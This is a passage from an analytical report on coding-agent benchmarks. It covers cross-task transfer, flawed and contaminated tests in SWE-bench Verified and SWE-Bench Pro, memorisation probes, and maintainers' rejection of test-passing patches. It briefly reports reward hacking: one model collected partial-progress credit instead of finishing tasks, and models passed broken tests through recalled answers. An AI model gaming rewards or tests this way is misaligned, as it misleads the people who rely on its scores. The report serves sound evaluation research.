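If the trained model learned general working habits, tasks outside software should teach some of them too. The same group had tested this two months earlier in *Cross-Benchmark Generalization in Long-Horizon Agents* (Mehta, Ritchie and colleagues, 2026). They trained a smaller open model, Qwen3.5-122B, on 363 long office tasks involving spreadsheets, documents, calendars and web pages. None was a software-engineering task, but the model's score rose from 20.5% to 26.3% on SWE-Bench Pro and from 44.9% to 47.7% on Terminal-Bench 2. Surge AI advertises the result on its website.

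A companion paper, *Post-Training on Office Work Improves Software Engineering* (Ritchie, Mehta and colleagues, 2026), compares the two models' behaviour on all 731 SWE-Bench Pro tasks. The share of runs in which the model ran a standard test program rose from 37.5% to 73.3%. The average patch shrank from 416 added lines to 112, and the model reread less of what it had already seen. These figures are stronger evidence of a change in habits than the hand-picked cases because they cover both successes and failures.

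Ritchie and colleagues count 77 SWE-Bench Pro tasks that the office-trained model newly solved, but its score rose by the equivalent of only about 42 tasks. If both numbers came from the same runs, the trained model also failed about 35 tasks that the original model had solved. That estimate is rough because the paired runs seem not to match the published scores exactly. On 40 held-out office tasks, for example, the paper counts 12 newly solved tasks, but the trained model's score of 27.5% corresponds to only 11 solved tasks in total.

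The training also included more than practice at office work:

- The tasks covered the command line, which coding agents use constantly, although not for programming.
- Before reinforcement learning, the model imitated 3,000 successful runs by a stronger model, Kimi K2.6. It may have copied that model's habit of testing its work, and the experiment cannot separate the two stages.
- The reward had a minimum for effort. A run that met none of the criteria could earn 0.40 by making six tool calls, using more than three different tools and stopping normally.

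Mehta and colleagues acknowledge that the effort reward may account for some of the gain, because a model that attempts and finishes more tasks will pass more of them. They did not train a version without it. An earlier version of the reward gave credit for partial progress within a run, and the model learned to collect that credit instead of completing the task.

The 5.8-point gain from office tasks and the 4.7-point gain from coding tasks are hard to compare, because the office experiment began with a weaker model, at 20.5%, and the coding experiment with a strong one, at 60.1%. Ritchie and colleagues did not train the weaker model on an equal amount of software work, so they cannot say whether office or coding tasks would have taught it more about programming. The office result does suggest that some of the improvement in the coding experiment may have little to do with code.

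### Practising only bug repair

Some coding models trained to fix bugs got worse at writing tests that expose them, although programmers who practise fixing bugs usually get better at writing such tests. Zhu, Gandhi and Neubig (2025), in *Training Versatile Coding Agents in Synthetic Environments*, tested models trained with SWE-Gym, R2E-Gym and SWE-smith on two other kinds of work. In SWT-Bench, an agent writes tests that reproduce a reported bug. In Commit-0, it writes a whole library from an almost empty project. The table compares the 32-billion-parameter versions.

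| Model | Repairing bugs: SWE-bench Verified (%) | Writing tests for bugs: SWT-Bench (%) | Writing libraries: Commit-0 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 Coder, before this training | 7.0 | 9.4 | 6.6 |
| SWE-Gym | 20.6 | 3.3 | 7.2 |
| R2E-Gym | 34.4 | 3.3 | 9.5 |
| SWE-smith | 40.2 | 13.8 | 7.5 |
| SWE-Playground (Zhu and colleagues) | 31.2 | 18.1 | 10.4 |

The R2E-Gym model became almost five times as good at repairing bugs but lost about two thirds of its score for writing tests. SWE-Gym's model lost just as much. One possible reason is that SWE-bench supplies the tests and grades only the repair, so training on successful repairs does little to reward good tests. But SWE-smith's model also trained on bug repair and improved at writing tests, so the task format alone doesn't determine the outcome. The successful runs used for training also differ in length, number and style, which may matter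 as much.

Zhu and colleagues built SWE-Playground, a pipeline in which a language model invents entire projects and then derives tasks from them. Their model's good results on SWT-Bench are less surprising given that 183 of its 704 training runs were on reproducing bugs. Another 28 were on building libraries.

In a smaller comparison, the same team trained 7-billion-parameter models on different parts of their data and measured bug repair. A model trained on 213 runs of bug repair scored 11.0% on SWE-bench Verified. Adding 280 runs of general programming left the score unchanged, but adding the runs on writing tests and building libraries, 704 in all, raised it to 17.0%. Practice at writing tests seems to have helped with bug repair, although the reverse had not reliably been true.

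All of these models learned by imitation, whereas the Surge AI coding model learned by trial and error. That difference might explain why these models lost a neighbouring skill while Surge AI's model improved on all six benchmarks its developers used. But the developers did not test the same things. Their benchmarks all require code or some other finished product, and none requires the agent to write tests for somebody else's bug.

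### New languages, new subjects and new interfaces

Skills seem to transfer more easily between programming languages. Ludwig, Ahmad and colleagues (2026), in *From SWE-ZERO to SWE-HERO*, trained a model only on Python tasks. It solved 62.2% of SWE-bench Verified, which is all Python, and 44.1% of SWE-bench Multilingual, which covers other languages.

In the first stage of training, the model imitated 300,000 runs in which a stronger model had repaired code without being able to execute it. In the second, it imitated 13,000 runs with working tests. Without the first stage, its score fell by 6.5 points on Python, to 55.7%, and by 13.3 points on the other languages, to 30.8%. The large and varied set of examples therefore helped about twice as much on languages the model had not practised.

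Ludwig and colleagues give no multilingual score for the model before training, so it is unclear how much the Python training contributed. The model had already read code in many languages. It probably lacked the routine of an agent, such as searching a repository, finding the faulty file and making a small edit, which is much the same in Java as in Python. Its teacher, the stronger model it imitated, also scored lower on the multilingual benchmark, by 14.9 points compared with the student's 18.1. Most of the student's drop may therefore reflect a harder benchmark or the teacher's weaknesses.

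*Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* (2025) examined more than 20 open models that do well on mathematical problems and found that only some had also improved in other subjects, including science questions, coding, planning and conversation. The training method seems to be part of the reason. According to the summary in *Cross-Benchmark Transfer from RL on Agentic Coding Tasks*, the gains from reinforcement learning on mathematics carried over to other subjects better than the gains from imitating solutions to the same problems.

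But the gains from trial-and-error training can be narrow too. In *Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?*, Xi, Guo and colleagues (2026) used GRPO to train small models in five simple environments: an online shop, a question-answering task with a search engine, a crafting game, a simulated household and a grid world. They trained a model in one environment at a time and tested it in all five. Training the 7-billion-parameter model in the shop raised its score there by 57.9 points, from 28.6 to 86.5. Its scores in the other four environments rose by an average of 4.75 points, though its household score fell slightly.

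Training in the grid world did more damage, lowering the model's score in the shop from 28.6 to 10.3 and its average score in the other environments by 3.2 points. Depending on which of the five environments it trained in, the model gained between 15 and 65 points in that environment, while its average change in the others ranged from −3.2 to 6.7 points.

Within a single environment, however, skills transfer easily. A model trained only on easy tasks in the shop improved its score on the hard ones from 17.4 to 77.5. Xi and colleagues link the weaker transfer between environments to differences in the background knowledge a task requires and in the format of the information the agent receives and the commands it gives.

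This helps explain why gains were narrow in the games but broad in coding. Terminal-Bench, DeepSWE and SWE-Marathon look very different to a customer, but in all of them the agent types commands into a computer, reads text and edits files. Even switching to an unfamiliar harness changes the task less than moving from a grid world to a shop. Model size may also matter, because the models in the games had 3 or 7 billion parameters and Kimi K2.7 Code has about a trillion. Nobody has run the coding experiment with a small model or the games with a very large one, so the two explanations can't yet be separated.

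A coding agent's practice at the command line gives some reason to expect improvement at other command-line work, and the office experiment extends this to tasks where the agent uses software through tools. There is much less reason to expect improvement at work that lacks this shared interface, such as understanding a vague request or deciding which of two features to build. For these tasks, the agent has to get its information from people, and no test shows when the work is done.

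### Variety and repetition

Developers can respond to narrow gains by widening the training set. Xi and colleagues found that training one model on a mixture of their environments balanced its performance better overall. Training on the environments one after another also worked, and the model lost little of its earlier skills. In *AgentRefine*, Fu, He and colleagues (2025) blamed the poor generalisation of earlier agents on overfitting to a few hand-made environments. They built a more diverse set, in which a strong model also corrected its own mistakes, and their agents did better on a range of other tasks.

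This gives some support to Patel's first remedy, adding more environments. The remedy works best when the new environments contain the missing skill or something close to it, as SWE-Playground's test-writing tasks did. Developers would still have to know which skills were missing and be able to grade them.

Repeated training on the same tasks can make an agent worse. Mehta and colleagues trained a model on their 363 office tasks for three passes. After the first pass, its choices became less varied. Its training reward fell during the second, and its performance was worse still by the third. They interpret this as a sign of overfitting. Of the experiments discussed here, this one most resembles Sutskever's over-practised student. They suggest that more varied tasks would help more than further passes, but did not test this. A direct test would compare three passes through 363 tasks with one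 pass through 1,089 different ones.

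## How much do memorised answers and faulty tests distort the scores?

A benchmark score is too high if the model saw the answers during training, and too low if the tests reject correct work. Both errors occur in the best-known programming benchmarks, sometimes on the same task. When a test requires something the task description leaves out, a model that remembers the original fix can pass, while a model that works out a correct fix will often fail.

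Let f be the share of a benchmark's tasks that are flawed, a the agent's pass rate on the sound tasks and b its pass rate on the flawed ones. The published score is

S = (1 − f) · a + f · b

The agent's success rate on sound tasks, a, measures how well it repairs code. Auditors can estimate f, the share of faulty tasks, by reading the tasks and their tests. The agent's pass rate on the faulty tasks, b, is harder to estimate because it depends on what the model remembers and how well it guesses.

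### The audit of SWE-bench Verified

By early 2026, progress on SWE-bench Verified had slowed, with the best score rising only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. To find out whether the remaining failures came from the models or the benchmark, OpenAI had at least six experienced engineers review each of the 138 problems that its 2025 model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 runs. Another team checked every flaw the engineers reported. At least 59.4% of the 138 problems had flaws that made them extremely difficult or impossible to solve, even for a very capable model or person.

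In 35.5% of the audited problems, the tests required one particular implementation. One task is to make the tool pylint show Python's type hints in its diagrams. The tests import a function called get_annotation, which the description never mentions, so a correct solution fails if it gives the function another name. In another 18.8%, the tests checked behaviour that the task description didn't ask for. A SymPy task describes one fault in a function for finding roots, but the original fix corrected three, and the tests cover all of them. A further 5.1% had other problems.

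About 82 of the benchmark's 500 problems (16.4%) are flawed. If an agent could pass them only by knowing details the description left out, the highest score it could earn honestly would be about 84%. A score well above that suggests that the model recalled the original fixes or happened to match the missing details.

But 84% isn't a strict ceiling, because a flawed test rejects only some correct solutions. An agent that reads the relevant pylint file may well choose the name get_annotation, since the file also contains the function get_visibility. Following a project's conventions is a skill that users want, and it raises b even when the agent hasn't memorised the answer. The 138 problems were also the hardest for o3, so the 59.4% doesn't apply to the other 362. Those probably have fewer tests that are too strict, but they may have tests that are too weak, which an audit of failures would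 miss.

OpenAI found signs of recall when its model GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that the company considered almost impossible. One of them, from Django, needs a new parameter called edit_only, though the task description doesn't require it. The model's written reasoning included the fact that such a parameter had been added around version 4.1, which comes from Django's release notes.

If those 31 tasks were all among the 82 flawed ones, b would be 38%. An agent with an overall score of 80.9% would then have solved 89% of the sound tasks, compared with 97% if b were zero. The overall score is published to a tenth of a point, but it leaves an eight-point range for the share of sound tasks solved.

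Brand and Denain had estimated a lower rate of flawed tasks in June 2025. They read 40 of the 85 problems that none of the top five leaderboard entries had solved, and judged 14 invalid. Applied to all 85, that rate implies that about 6% of the benchmark is invalid. Applying it also to problems that only one or two of the five had solved gives 10%. OpenAI's 16.4% may be higher because OpenAI examined more problems, with more reviewers for each.

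These judgments are partly subjective. In one task that Brand and Denain called invalid, the issue mentions a failure with negative hours, and the tests also check negative minutes. Many engineers would expect a careful colleague to handle both. Epoch AI now labels the benchmark "Flawed", although its page still gives the earlier estimate of 5 to 10%.

### Errors in both directions in SWE-Bench Pro

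OpenAI recommended that developers switch to the harder SWE-Bench Pro. Five months later, in July 2026, OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* withdrew the recommendation. The best score on the 731 public tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. That speed raises the question of whether developers trained their models toward the benchmark, as well as whether the models memorised answers.

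An automatic filter picked out 286 suspicious tasks. Software agents then examined each one in its working environment, and a researcher made the final decision. This review judged 200 tasks (27.4% of the benchmark) broken. A separate review by five engineers per task judged 249 (34.1%) broken. OpenAI settled on an estimate of about 30%. Many of the faults resembled those in SWE-bench Verified, such as overly strict tests and missing requirements. Other tasks had tests so thin that an incomplete fix could pass, which raises scores. The engineers gave this as the most common problem for 9.4% of the benchmark, and the agents for 4.1%.

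The best model's score of 80.3% means it solved about 587 tasks. If the agents' review was right, only 531 tasks are sound, so the model must have passed at least 56 of the 200 broken ones. Thin tests can explain about 30 of those passes. The other passes, at least 26, must have come on tasks with overly strict tests or incomplete or misleading descriptions. The model could have remembered the answers or guessed well on those. A model can evidently pass a "broken" task, but the result is unreliable.

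The LessWrong post *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse* describes a separate audit of the whole public set, which found 15 to 24% of the tasks unsolvable. That range is lower than OpenAI's, as expected, since the count leaves out tasks that are too easy to pass.

In October 2026, Dan, Da and colleagues published a repaired version of SWE-Bench Pro in *SWE-Bench Pro V2*. Most of the team works at Scale AI, which built the original. The team hired 23 engineers, who spent 404 hours on the tasks. It repaired 391 tasks and removed 89.

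| Defect | Effect on scores | Repaired | Removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tests require something the instructions leave out | Lowers | 119 | 22 |
| Instructions contradict the tests | Lowers | 10 | 5 |
| Faulty grading program or environment | Lowers | 228 | 19 |
| Instructions give away the solution | Raises | 18 | 4 |
| Tests miss part of the change | Raises | 1 | 33 |
| Other | Unclear | 15 | 6 |

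Defects that lower scores outnumber those that raise them by 403 to 56. Most of the difference comes from the grading program. Many repairs to it only stopped it from running unrelated tests and may never have changed a result. Without the grading program's row, the count is 156 to 56. Because many repairs may not have affected results, the 480 tasks that the team repaired or removed can't be compared directly with OpenAI's 30%.

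The repairs to the instructions had clearer effects. One task asks for a scanner that lists the applications installed on a Mac. When the scanner can't read an application's name, the test requires "Sample", but the instructions had led agents to report "Sample.app". After the engineers added a sentence saying that the ".app" ending should be removed, all five systems the team compared solved the task, which none had done before. To check such edits, a second engineer who had seen neither the original task nor its solution wrote code from the new text alone. The team kept an edit only if that code passed the hidden tests.

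Claude Opus 5 solved 99.4% of the 642 remaining tasks, and the weakest of the eleven systems solved 87.2%. Many of the failures on the old version must therefore have been caused by flaws in the benchmark. But clearer instructions also make a task easier, and the repairs don't remove any answers the models may have memorised. Dan and colleagues acknowledge that the public projects and their fixes are older than the models tested. The new version also includes safeguards against reward hacking during a test, which inflates scores too.

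### Asking models what they remember

Outsiders usually can't search a developer's training data, so they look for signs of memorisation in a model's behaviour. One method is to ask the model for details it could not work out from the question. OpenAI gave GPT-5 the full solution to each problem in SWE-bench Verified and had it question three other models for up to 15 turns, adapting its approach as it went. Another model judged how much task-specific information each answer contained. The strongest cases were checked again to make sure that GPT-5 had not given the answer away.

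All three models reproduced details of some tasks. Claude Opus 4.5 quoted a programmer's comment from the Astropy library word for word. Gemini 3 Flash, given only a task's identifier, produced the task's description and the corrected text pattern for validating usernames. The example from GPT-5.2 is weaker. Shown a line saying that a login function shouldn't query the database when the username is missing, the model replied that the function should return early in that case, as most programmers would. It also included a check for a missing password, which is more telling because that check was in the original fix but not in the quoted line.

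OpenAI published examples but did not report the share of problems each model remembered. A model may also recall more under the method's persistent questioning than it uses in an ordinary run.

Liang, Garg and Zilouchian Moghaddam (2025), in *The SWE-Bench Illusion*, compared models' recall on benchmark tasks with their recall on similar tasks from elsewhere. They gave ten OpenAI and Anthropic models from 2024 and 2025 the name of a project and the text of an issue, without any of the code, and asked which file needed changing. o3 named a correct file for 76% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified. It managed 59% for newer issues from the same projects and 55% for issues from seven other popular Python projects, including NumPy and pandas. (The paper's text gives 53% as the highest result for any model on the outside projects, slightly less than its own chart.)

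When Liang and colleagues left out the issues that mention the file, o3's results were lower but followed the same pattern, with 70% on SWE-bench Verified, 50% on newer issues and 47% on the outside projects.

Researchers deleted the functions that the original fix had changed and asked models to rewrite them from the issue and the rest of the file. They then measured what share of the five-token sequences in the output also appeared in the original code (a token is a word or part of a word). For Claude 4 Opus, the overlap was 34.9% on SWE-bench Verified, 18.2% on newer issues from the same projects and 13.9% on outside projects.

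This is good evidence that the models had seen the code, but weaker evidence that they had learned the fixes. On SWE-bench Verified, their output was only a few percentage points closer to the corrected functions than to the faulty ones. On the newer issues, most models' output was closer to the faulty version, as expected if they knew the old code and had never seen the fix.

In a third test, the models received the code that comes just before a change and had to continue it. They reproduced at least one changed passage exactly in 11.7 to 31.6% of the tasks, depending on the model. Some changes are only a line or two long, so a good programmer might guess them. Liang and colleagues ran this test only on SWE-bench Verified, so there is no figure from unfamiliar projects to show how often models guess correctly without having memorised the answer.

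Task selection could also explain part of the pattern. The screening of SWE-bench Verified favoured tasks with clear descriptions, which make the faulty file easier to name. None of these tests measures how much memorisation raises an agent's score. An agent with a command line can find a file by searching for it, so knowing the path already may save it only a few steps.

Some researchers have argued that memorisation has little effect on scores. *Can Old Tests Do New Tricks for Resolving SWE Issues?* (2025) cites the original SWE-bench paper's claim that models did no better on older issues, which they were more likely to have seen, than on newer ones. But the models tested in the SWE-bench paper solved very few issues of any age, so a benefit from memorisation would have been hard to detect.

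*SWE Atlas* (2026), a newer coding benchmark that also uses existing code, compared agents' successful patches with the original fixes. The agents had mostly written their own code instead of reproducing the published patch. This rules out widespread copying from memory, but a model could still have remembered which file to change and what the fix was, then written the change in its own words.

Developers can also remove suspect tasks before reporting a score. According to *SWE Atlas*, Anthropic screened three SWE-bench variants for signs of memorisation when it released Claude Opus 4.7, and left the flagged problems out of its headline figures. Leaving them out makes the figures more credible, but the figures then depend on the company's own screening of its model.

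Researchers disagree about whether a solution given in the task itself should count as contamination. *Cross-Context Verification* (2026) cites a 2024 study by Aleithan and colleagues in which the issue or its comments contained the solution for 32.67% of successful patches. Brand and Denain object that real bug reports often suggest a fix and that many projects ask for one. They consider such tasks realistic but easy, and a high score on them fair.

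### Disguising the repository

A more direct way to measure the effect on scores is to change how a task looks without changing the bug. In *Schrödinger's Code Repository*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026) first checked how much models remembered. Human reviewers revealed each issue piece by piece and noted when a model supplied details it had not been given. Every model showed some recall on more than 65% of SWE-bench Verified tasks, and recalled parts of the actual patch or tests on more than 18%. The 65% figure counts naming the right file as recall, but a model that knows Django well might do that without having seen the issue.

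They then disguised the tasks in four ways. They reworded the issue, consistently renamed the project's files, classes and functions (Django's QuerySet might become LedgerSuite), reordered definitions within files, and rewrote the code near the bug without changing its behaviour. For the last two changes, they checked that the bug was still there and that tests of other behaviour still passed. After each run, they translated the agent's patch back into the original names and graded it with the usual tests.

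| Model | Original tasks solved (%) | Disguised tasks solved (%) | Average actions, original | Average actions, disguised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 44.6 | 36.2 | 20.5 | 33.1 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 46.8 | 35.6 | 11.3 | 19.8 |
| DeepSeek-v4-Flash | 72.8 | 66.8 | 46.2 | 99.8 |
| Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite | 56.7 | 42.3 | 51.0 | 92.4 |

The scores fell by 6.0 to 14.4 points. Gemini's figures, which include the largest drop, come from the 300 tasks with the strongest signs of leakage, so they probably overstate the effect on the whole benchmark. Rewording the issue alone lowered scores by 0 to 2 points, while renaming alone lowered them by 6.0 to 7.4. The models seem to have relied much more on familiarity with the projects than on recognition of the issue text.

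The agents also needed more actions in the disguised projects. On one Django task, an agent took 37 actions in the original project and 217 in the disguised one, and submitted the same patch both times. Exploring the code accounted for more than 80% of the extra actions that Chen and colleagues analysed. DeepSeek lost the fewest points, perhaps because it explored much more than the others, so its score doesn't reflect most of the effect of losing familiar names.

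Renaming may also make a task harder for reasons unrelated to memory. Any programmer can roughly tell what a class called "QuerySet" does, but the name "LedgerSuite" is misleading. Even a person who had never seen Django would probably take longer with "LedgerSuite". Renaming could also remove the conventions that help an agent guess a name the tests require.

Chen and colleagues tested this objection with 110 tasks that appeared after GPT-5.4-mini's release. The model solved 19 of them (17.27%) whether or not they were disguised, which suggests that the disguise doesn't make unfamiliar tasks harder to solve. On SWE-bench Verified, the model solved about a quarter fewer tasks when they were disguised. The same proportional drop among the 19 solved tasks would be fewer than five. Chance could easily hide a difference that small, so the result supports their explanation but doesn't settle it.

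### New tasks and private code

Answers to tasks newer than the model cannot have leaked into its training data. GPT-5.4-mini solved 46.8% of SWE-bench Verified but 17.27% of 110 newer tasks, a gap of 29.5 points. *SWE-bench Goes Live!* had earlier found a similarly large gap using newly collected issues.

Memorisation probably explains only part of the gap between the model's scores on SWE-bench Verified and on the newer tasks. Disguising the projects in SWE-bench Verified lowered its score by 11.2 points, but that was still 18 points above its score on the newer tasks. The rest of the gap could come from answers the model remembered despite the disguise, from the newer tasks being harder, or from unclear descriptions and faulty tests that nobody had screened out of them.

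Chen and colleagues took the newer tasks from SWE-rebench, a project that keeps collecting issues from GitHub. *SWE-rebench V2* (Badertdinov, Nekrashevich and colleagues, 2026) describes the project's latest pipeline, which starts with about 580,000 candidate tasks. A software agent installs each project, and the pipeline checks the human fix against the tests, as SWE-Gym's did, repeating the run three times to remove tasks with inconsistent results. Three language models must then agree that the issue is clear enough to work from. This left 32,079 tasks in 20 programming languages.

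Nobody checks each task by hand, so some flawed ones get through. Badertdinov and colleagues label tasks whose tests seem too strict or whose descriptions seem too vague, so other researchers can leave them out. They built the collection mainly for training agents. A test that depends on new tasks has to keep replacing those that developers have already used for training.

Private code avoids that problem as long as it stays private. *SWE-Bench Pro* (Deng, Da and colleagues, 2025) divides its 1,865 tasks into three sets. The 731 public tasks come from open-source projects with licences that the team hoped would discourage companies from training on the code. Another 276 come from the private code of start-ups, which sold the team access. The remaining 858, which the team keeps secret, come from other open-source projects.

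Two models have published results on both the public and the start-up tasks. GPT-5 solved 41.8% of the public tasks and 15.7% of the start-up tasks, and Claude Sonnet 4 solved 42.7% and 9.1%. If the two sets were equally difficult, familiarity with public code would explain these gaps of 26 and 34 points. The start-up tasks are probably harder, though, since private code may be messier and less documented.

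The difference in difficulty between the public and private tasks may also vary by model. Claude Sonnet 4 did slightly better than GPT-5 on the public tasks but solved far fewer of the private ones, about 25 compared with about 43. This could mean that Claude had benefited more from seeing the public code, or that GPT-5 was better at the kind of work the start-ups needed.

The cause may not matter much to a company choosing an agent to work on its own code. Its programmers will encounter the unfamiliar names and the poor documentation together, so the score on private code is the better guide to what they can expect. The figures are old, since they describe models from 2025.

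The 858 secret tasks offer a fairer test of memorisation, because Deng and colleagues designed them to mirror the public set. If a new model scored much higher on the public tasks than on the secret ones, it would be unlikely that the secret tasks were simply harder. Faulty tests would also distort the comparison less, since the team built both sets in the same way and should have made similar mistakes in each. They kept the secret set for this kind of check and published no scores on it with the benchmark.

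## Would maintainers accept the code that passes the tests?

To find out how often maintainers turn down code that passes the tests, METR (2026) showed agents' patches to four active maintainers, who decide what goes into their projects. Two work on scikit-learn, a machine-learning library, one on Sphinx, which generates documentation, and one on pytest, a testing tool. These projects supply 95 of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified. The maintainers reviewed 296 patches by five models released between mid-2024 and late 2025, all run in the same harness. METR placed each patch in a private copy of the project as it stood when the issue was open, and the maintainers either accepted it or requested changes on GitHub, as they normally do. They weren't told who had written each patch, but they may sometimes have guessed, since agents' code has recognisable patterns and a maintainer might remember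 a fix that her project had merged.

The private copies couldn't run the automatic style checks and tests that projects normally apply to every change, so METR told the maintainers that the patches had passed a set of tests. It also asked them to ignore missing tests, which favoured the agents because they hadn't been told to write proper ones.

METR counted any patch that failed the benchmark's own tests as a rejection. To check this, maintainers reviewed 31 failing patches on 27 issues and found a valid patch for only one issue. The sample was small and not random, and OpenAI's audit suggests that overly strict tests are more common than this check found, so the true acceptance rate may be somewhat higher.

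### Adjusting for inconsistent reviewers

Maintainers don't always agree with each other or with their project's past decisions, so METR had them review 47 human-written patches that the projects had already merged. The maintainers accepted only 68%.

METR then divided each agent's acceptance rate by 0.68, the acceptance rate of the human patches. An agent whose patches maintainers accept on 34% of the issues therefore scores 50%. The test scores need no such adjustment, since every human patch passes the tests.

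Maintainers' acceptance rate was on average 34.9 points below the test score before the adjustment and 24.2 points (standard error 2.7) below it afterwards. These figures imply that the agents passed the tests on about 58% of issues and that maintainers accepted their patches on about 23%, or 33% after the adjustment. On those averages, maintainers would reject 61% of the patches that pass the tests, or 42% after the adjustment. METR summarises the adjusted rejection rate as roughly half.

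Dividing by 0.68 assumes that maintainers sometimes reject good patches but never accept bad ones. Let q be the share of test-passing patches that are good enough to merge and e the chance that a maintainer accepts a bad one. The share she accepts is

0.68q + e(1 − q)

With 39% accepted and e = 0, q is 58%. If maintainers also let through one bad patch in ten, q falls to 51%.

The baseline is also uncertain because it comes from only 47 patches. Its 95% interval runs from about 55% to 81%, and METR's published margins of error don't include this uncertainty. The gap would be about 16 points at the low end of that range and 30 at the high end. The gap also varies between projects. It is 18.3 points in scikit-learn, 23.3 in Sphinx and 43.1 in pytest, where a single maintainer judged every patch.

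Across the five models, maintainers' acceptance also rose 9.6 points a year more slowly than test scores did. METR calls this weak evidence. The standard error is 5.5 points, and in scikit-learn maintainers' acceptance rose faster than test scores. The difference shrinks to 4.1 points a year, with a standard error of 12.1, if GPT-5 is left out. GPT-5 was the only one of the five that did not have the best SWE-bench Verified score when it came out.

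The LessWrong post *Are LLMs not getting better?* concluded from these merge rates that language models had not improved at programming for over a year. Five models are too few to show that, especially since one of them changes the trend so much.

### Why maintainers refused patches

The maintainers gave a main reason for each rejection: the patch didn't fix the issue or had bugs, it broke other code, or its quality was poor, for example because it was verbose or ignored the project's standards. So some patches passed the tests but didn't work correctly. Other researchers, in a study cited in *What's in a Benchmark?* (2026), examined patches by three systems on SWE-bench Verified and judged that 7.8% of those that passed the tests were incorrect.

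Maintainers' reasons for rejecting patches changed from model to model. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the tests far more often than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but maintainers also found more cases where its patches passed without fixing the issue. Claude Opus 4 had only slightly more patches accepted than its predecessor. On many issues where that model had failed the tests, Opus 4 wrote a patch that passed but was badly written. Claude Sonnet 4.5 improved mainly in code quality, where GPT-5 was well behind the Anthropic models.

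Simon Ritter of the Java company Azul, quoted in LeadDev's *AI-generated code passes far more automated tests than human* (2026), noted that maintainers rarely rejected a patch for breaking other code. He also thought some of their verdicts on quality were matters of opinion. The human baseline corrects for part of this, since the same maintainers judged the human code by the same tastes. It wouldn't correct for a dislike of harmless things that agents do and people don't, such as writing long explanatory comments.

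METR also converted the results into time horizons. An agent's time horizon is the time a person needs for tasks at which the agent succeeds half the time.

| Model | Test-passing patches reviewed | Time horizon by the tests (minutes) | Time horizon by maintainers' decisions (minutes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 30 | 4 | 2 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 51 | 31 | 6 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 60 | 35 | 4 |
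| GPT-5 | 61 | 39 | 2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 63 | 50 | 8 |

These estimates are rough. SWE-bench Verified gives only ranges for how long its tasks take, such as 15 minutes to an hour. It also has few very short or very long tasks, so the fitted curves extend beyond most of the data. METR doesn't mention adjusting these estimates for the 68% baseline. If it didn't, the maintainers' column is too low, because even the human patches would succeed only 68% of the time.

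### Would feedback or better prompting close the gap?

Each agent had only one attempt and no feedback, so METR does not claim that the agents were incapable of writing acceptable code. The agents ran in one basic set-up, and METR thinks better prompting would likely fix many of the problems with quality and project standards.

The maintainers also estimated how close each patch was to something they would merge, which gives some idea of how much a quick revision could achieve. If patches rated more than 80% of the way there count as accepted, the unadjusted gap between tests and maintainers falls from 34.9 points to 23.8. By the maintainers' estimates, about a third of the rejected patches that had passed the tests were near-misses, and the rest needed more than a small correction.

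A smaller study, METR's *Research Update* (2025), estimated how many minutes it would take to repair an agent's code. Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted 18 issues from two large open-source projects, which had taken human maintainers an average of 1.3 hours each. It passed the human-written tests in 38% of runs (±19 percentage points). METR's staff reviewed 15 of its patches in full and judged that none could be merged without changes.

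| Problem | Patches failing the tests (11) | Patches passing the tests (4) |
|---|---|---|
| Core function missing or wrong | 100% | 25% |
| Too few tests | 91% | 100% |
| Missing or incorrect documentation | 89% | 75% |
| Formatting or type errors | 73% | 75% |
| Other problems of quality | 64% | 50% |

Apart from the core function, passing the tests made little difference to how often these problems occurred, though four patches are very few to judge by. Every patch had at least three of the five problems. Missing tests, which the maintainers in the 2026 study ignored, don't explain why the earlier result was worse, since every patch had at least two other problems. One likely reason is that the earlier tasks were much larger, with human solutions that changed over 500 lines on average, compared with about 17 in the later sample.

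METR estimated that a person would need an average of 26 minutes to make each of the four test-passing patches mergeable, and an average of 42 minutes per patch across all 15. The original work took about 78 minutes, so a rejected patch could still save time if instructing the agent and reviewing its work took less than about 36 minutes. The estimates are rough guesses by people who did not maintain the projects. They suggest that rejection is a poor measure of a patch's value, but also that review can quickly use up the time saved.

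Some of the problems look easy to fix with better instructions, since a project can tell an agent to write documentation and run the formatter. METR had spent only a few hours on its instructions and thought that examples specific to each project might help, but it did not test how many problems such changes would fix.

Progress in the models may matter more than prompting. Joel Becker, a co-author of the 2026 study, argued that AI capabilities double every three to six months, so even a two- to tenfold gap closes fast, according to The Decoder's *Half of AI-written code that passes industry test would get rejected*. Going from Sonnet 4.5's 8-minute horizon to 50 minutes takes about 2.6 doublings, or 8 to 16 months at that pace. By then, agents would have reached the level that the old scores indicated, but the test-based horizon would also have grown and might still overstate what maintainers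 accept.

### Benchmarks that grade fitness to merge

Newer models were already available when METR published its results in March 2026, and *Are LLMs not getting better?* pointed out that nobody had measured their merge rates as carefully. Several benchmarks have since tried to build maintainers' standards into the grader, which is cheaper than asking maintainers to review every patch.

The most elaborate test of this is FrontierCode, from Cognition, the company that sells the coding agent Devin. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes how more than 20 open-source maintainers wrote 150 tasks for their own projects, spending over 40 hours on each. The maintainers also wrote the grading criteria and marked some as blockers, meaning that a maintainer would refuse a patch that failed one. A patch that fails any blocker scores zero. Any other patch scores the weighted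 share of all the criteria it meets.

FrontierCode uses ordinary tests to check what a patch does and a language model to judge its readability and style. It also uses checks that SWE-bench lacks. The grader evaluates the agent's own tests by running them on the original, faulty code, where they should fail. It limits which files a patch may touch and how many lines it may change. A language model can adapt the grader's tests to the agent's code before they run, so that a good solution isn't rejected over a function's name.

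In one task, the agent has to add a function, LOG_WARNING, to a C++ program and use it wherever the program prints a warning. For warnings several lines long, Claude Opus 4.8 called the new function for the first line and sent the remaining lines straight to the error output. The user sees the same text either way, but if a programmer later changes where LOG_WARNING sends its messages, the first line of each of these warnings will go to one place and the rest to another. The maintainer had made this a blocker, so the patch scored zero, though in a real review she could have asked for the change in one sentence.

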